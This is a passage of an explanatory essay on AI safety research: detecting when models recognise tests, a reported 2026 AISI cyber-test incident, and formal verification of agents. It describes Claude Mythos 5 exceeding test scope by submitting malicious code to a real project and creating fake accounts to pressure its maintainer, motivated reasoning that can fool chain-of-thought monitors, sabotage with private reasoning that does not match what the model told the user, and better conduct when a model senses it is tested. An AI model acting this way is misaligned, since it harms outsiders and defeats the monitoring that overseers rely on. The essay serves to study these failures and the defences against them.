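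### Finding test recognition in the activations

A language model can infer from the text that a scenario looks staged. Developers now check for this by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, and the activations for signs that the model distinguishes tests from real use without writing it down.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, reports an early attempt at the second kind of search on a commercial model before release. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, gives an outside account of the method, which works roughly as follows:

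1. Use sparse autoencoders to find features that relate to tests and that became more active during training.
2. Find further directions by comparing activations on contrasting sentences, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.
3. Run the model on test scenarios while shifting its activations h away from such a direction v, for example h′ = h - αv, where α sets the strength.
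4. Compare its behaviour with and without the shift.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the features that grew included "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". They were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so part of its good behaviour in tests depended on these features. Anthropic found that even with the features suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

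The increase in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, with no intent to deceive. A feature for "AI safety" may also represent more than test recognition, so suppressing it could remove some of the model's reasons for acting safely. The features also explained only a small part of the variation between runs in whether the model mentioned a test or misbehaved.

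The next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the same problem. In its system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often remarked that these were tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real situations.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural tests, interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing about this. Searching only the chain of thought would have missed these cases.

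Suppression again made a difference, though a limited one. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that it made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The altered model still misbehaved less than unaltered earlier ones. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

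In September 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic writes that outside testing by the evaluator METR was consistent with its own assessment. It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the estimate changed because of observed behaviour rather than findings about a network's internals.

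### A cyber test that reached real people

One of these incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

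During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated persona. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took the model's summary from just before it submitted the code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue while another program generated made-up results for its commands. Separately, they asked the model directly about the situation.

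After about four added facts, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even after 16 added facts. When the prompt also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A model's answers about a situation are therefore poor evidence of how it will act in that situation in the middle of a long task.

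The reasoning was also unreliable. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a file with instructions for AI coding assistants showed that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because it includes a harmless-looking justification.

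### Fewer attacks, more remarks about tests

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 never did.

This looks like progress, but the newer Anthropic models also identified the scenario as a possible test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising tests. They distinguish this from judging the surroundings to be simulated, which could have the opposite effect and make a model attack more readily than it would in deployment, because the target seems unreal. GPT-6 Astra stated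 in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its figure of 32 per cent is hard to interpret.

Suppressing test recognition inside Mythos 5.1 and repeating the scenarios would be a more direct way to separate the two explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues instead relied on written reasoning and answers, which can be more misleading in some models than in others. UK AISI let models continue a task in which they had already begun to sabotage research. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview kept sabotaging, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user. For two earlier models, the figure was 5 to 8 per cent.

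Even suppression covers only the cues that researchers have found. Directions derived from staged blackmail emails may have little to do with a cue such as a server's security certificate, which Mythos 5 examined in one run to check whether it had reached the real GitHub. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability as a known problem with sparse autoencoders, one of the tools used to search for such cues, because retraining one from a different random start can yield different features. If suppression does not change the model's behaviour, the model may not depend on recognising tests, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong directions.

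### Why whole-agent proofs are out of reach

A proof would not depend on finding the right cue, but the network, the size of the input and the environment all make it hard to prove properties of a whole language-model agent.

The tools for ReLU networks divide a problem into pieces on which the network is linear. Attention has no such pieces. For each token i, it computes scores sᵢⱼ that compare the token with every token j, turns them into weights and takes a weighted average of values vⱼ:

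aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The scores, the weights and the values all depend on the input, and the formula multiplies them together. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and scores between -1 and 1. The true output is always 10 because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and so bounds the output between 2.4 and 17.6. Better bounds preserve some of the relation between the weights, but errors still accumulate over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens. In their overview of tools, Marzari and colleagues list transformer support only for single decisions and mark it as not ready for reinforcement learning. Even the tiny vision transformers at VNN-COMP caused difficulties.

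The proofs for large image classifiers concerned small changes to a picture. A similar proof for text might show that replacing one word with a synonym doesn't change the answer, but it would guarantee little about an agent's conduct. A developer cares about the set of all requests that would harm an outsider, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically.

The closed-loop property, that Mythos 5 never harms an outsider, is even harder to prove because a verifier would need a model of GitHub, the maintainer and everyone who later installs the software. Marzari and colleagues describe how quickly the required computation grows even when a formal model exists. The verifier has to combine the environment with an automaton that tracks whether a run still meets its specification, and the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

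### Proofs about the code around the agent

Engineers can prove narrower properties without analysing the network. They can verify what the agent produces. For example, if it writes a sorting program, a proof checker can confirm that the program sorts every possible list. They can also put a small program between the agent and its tools and prove that this program blocks every action that breaks an explicit rule. This is similar to a shield, but most such rules concern one action at a time, so enforcing them doesn't require solving a game against the environment.

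For the AISI test, a rule could be that the agent may connect only to addresses on a list. A gate that enforces this rule would have stopped the attack on the maintainer, whatever justification the model generated. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no way around the gate, which depends on the operating system and the network. Under this rule, an agent can't do work that requires the open internet.

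Rules can also track the flow of information, as in CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors described in 2025. It protects agents against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside text. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the outside text and returns only data. The system records where each piece of data came from and checks the data against rules before any tool receives it. An email can then supply an address or a date but can't add a new step to the program. Agents completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks with this protection and 84 per cent without it.

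CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is harmless and that the first model translates it correctly. The guarantee would have helped little at AISI, where the agent itself chose to attack, without any instruction planted by an outsider. An action can also obey every rule and still be wrong. For example, a gate can prove that an email goes only to approved colleagues, but not that its contents are true.

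### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to extend such guarantees to effects on the world. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In symbols, the aim is a statement such as

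Pr(harm | π, M) ≤ ε for every model M in a set 𝓜,

where π is the system's policy and ε is a small number.

This proposal has the same form as the proofs for robot controllers, but with a far more ambitious M. In one version, which Dalrymple has pursued in a British research programme, a powerful AI works in isolation and produces a proof along with a simpler controller for a defined task, such as balancing an electricity grid. People deploy the controller only if the proof passes, so the powerful AI can be untrustworthy, just as the network that proposes a Lyapunov function can be wrong. The proposal therefore doesn't require anyone to verify a giant transformer directly.

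Andrew Dickson objected a few months later in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantee extends to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, an accurate enough model would have to include human bodies and societies, and nobody could measure their starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson didn't think better AI would remove these limits in time. He also argued that a proof wouldn't be easy for others to check, because someone would have to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that the proof still described it.

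The proposal already partly addresses this objection, since the world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes uncertainty and errs on the side of caution. Engineers build bridges this way, with margins for loads and materials they can't predict exactly. A monitor with a safe fallback, like the one for the cart with the overpowered motor, can catch some of the remaining errors if it reacts in time. Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, who also defended the approach in 2024, put much of their hope in software and hardware designed to be easy to verify formally.

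These replies are convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers know the equations and failure is clearly defined. They are weaker for an open-ended agent. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence harmful to people would require the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing. Proving that it makes only sequences on an approved list is feasible, but someone would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences belong on the list.

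### What AI-written proofs change

Proving properties of software used to take too much work for most projects. Researchers who verified the operating-system kernel seL4 in 2009 wrote some 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code, which took around 20 person-years. AI systems now write long proofs in formal languages such as Lean, whose checker rejects any proof with a wrong step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Verifying gates, operating systems and other code around an agent should therefore take much less work. AI could also help neural-network verifiers to output checkable proofs, as VNN-COMP's organisers hope.

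The choice of specification becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a sorting program with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This missing requirement is easy to find, but no one knows the full list of requirements for "don't harm outsiders". If the AI writes the specification as well as the proof, people have to check the specification with particular care.

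An AI prover also can't prove a false claim. Mythos 5 did attack outsiders, so no proof can exist that it never does. Even when a large network does have a property, the proof may be too long for any computer to write. A better prover wouldn't change the fact that the general verification problem is NP-hard, but it could find structure in a particular network that makes the proof shorter.

### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

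*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The transformers were trained from different random starts to output the largest number in a short list of integers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers, but there are too many lists of ten, about 10¹⁸, to try them all.

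The networks use a simple method. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can use this to treat many inputs at once. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a number n gets the attention score 2n. If the largest number is 10 and the other three are at most 9, the weight on the 10 is at least

e²⁰ / (e²⁰ + 3e¹⁸) = 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²) ≈ 0.71.

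If a weight above one half is enough for the right output, this one line covers all 1,000 choices of the other three numbers. The real networks are less tidy, so the researchers' more careful proofs checked combinations of three quantities, such as the largest number and the next largest. There are about 64³ = 262,144 cases, and the exponent stays at three for longer lists.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which a computer applied to the trained networks. The careful strategies guaranteed an accuracy well above 90 per cent, close to the networks' true accuracy. Those that needed less computation, and replaced more of the network with a simplified description, guaranteed about 80 per cent or less. Writing shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful description guaranteed a higher accuracy. Researchers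 who claim to know how a network works can therefore test their explanation strictly by checking how much accuracy it guarantees on its own.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless noise, the small part of the weights that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which 1,000 errors of 0.01 each all point in the same direction and add up to 10. Independent errors of that size would typically total about 0.3. These worst-case allowances compound through the network. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have therefore looked for a type of formal argument in which independence can be assumed where nobody has found a connection. Such an argument could be much shorter than a proof, but it would not guarantee its conclusion.

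Later work extended compact proofs to other small networks. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and co-authors studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Proofs based on explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound, which exposed gaps in those explanations. Chun Hei Yip and co-authors analysed a network that adds numbers on a clock face. They found that its ReLU layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle, and used this to bound the layer's output without checking every input separately.

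The transformers that find the largest number have fewer than 10,000 weights, and Qwen3-235B has more than 20 million times as many. The small transformers' task also has a one-line definition of the right answer, so there is a clear statement to prove. A compact proof about most of what a language-model agent does, such as choosing between a permitted route and an attack on a third party's software, would first need a similar definition of correct behavior.
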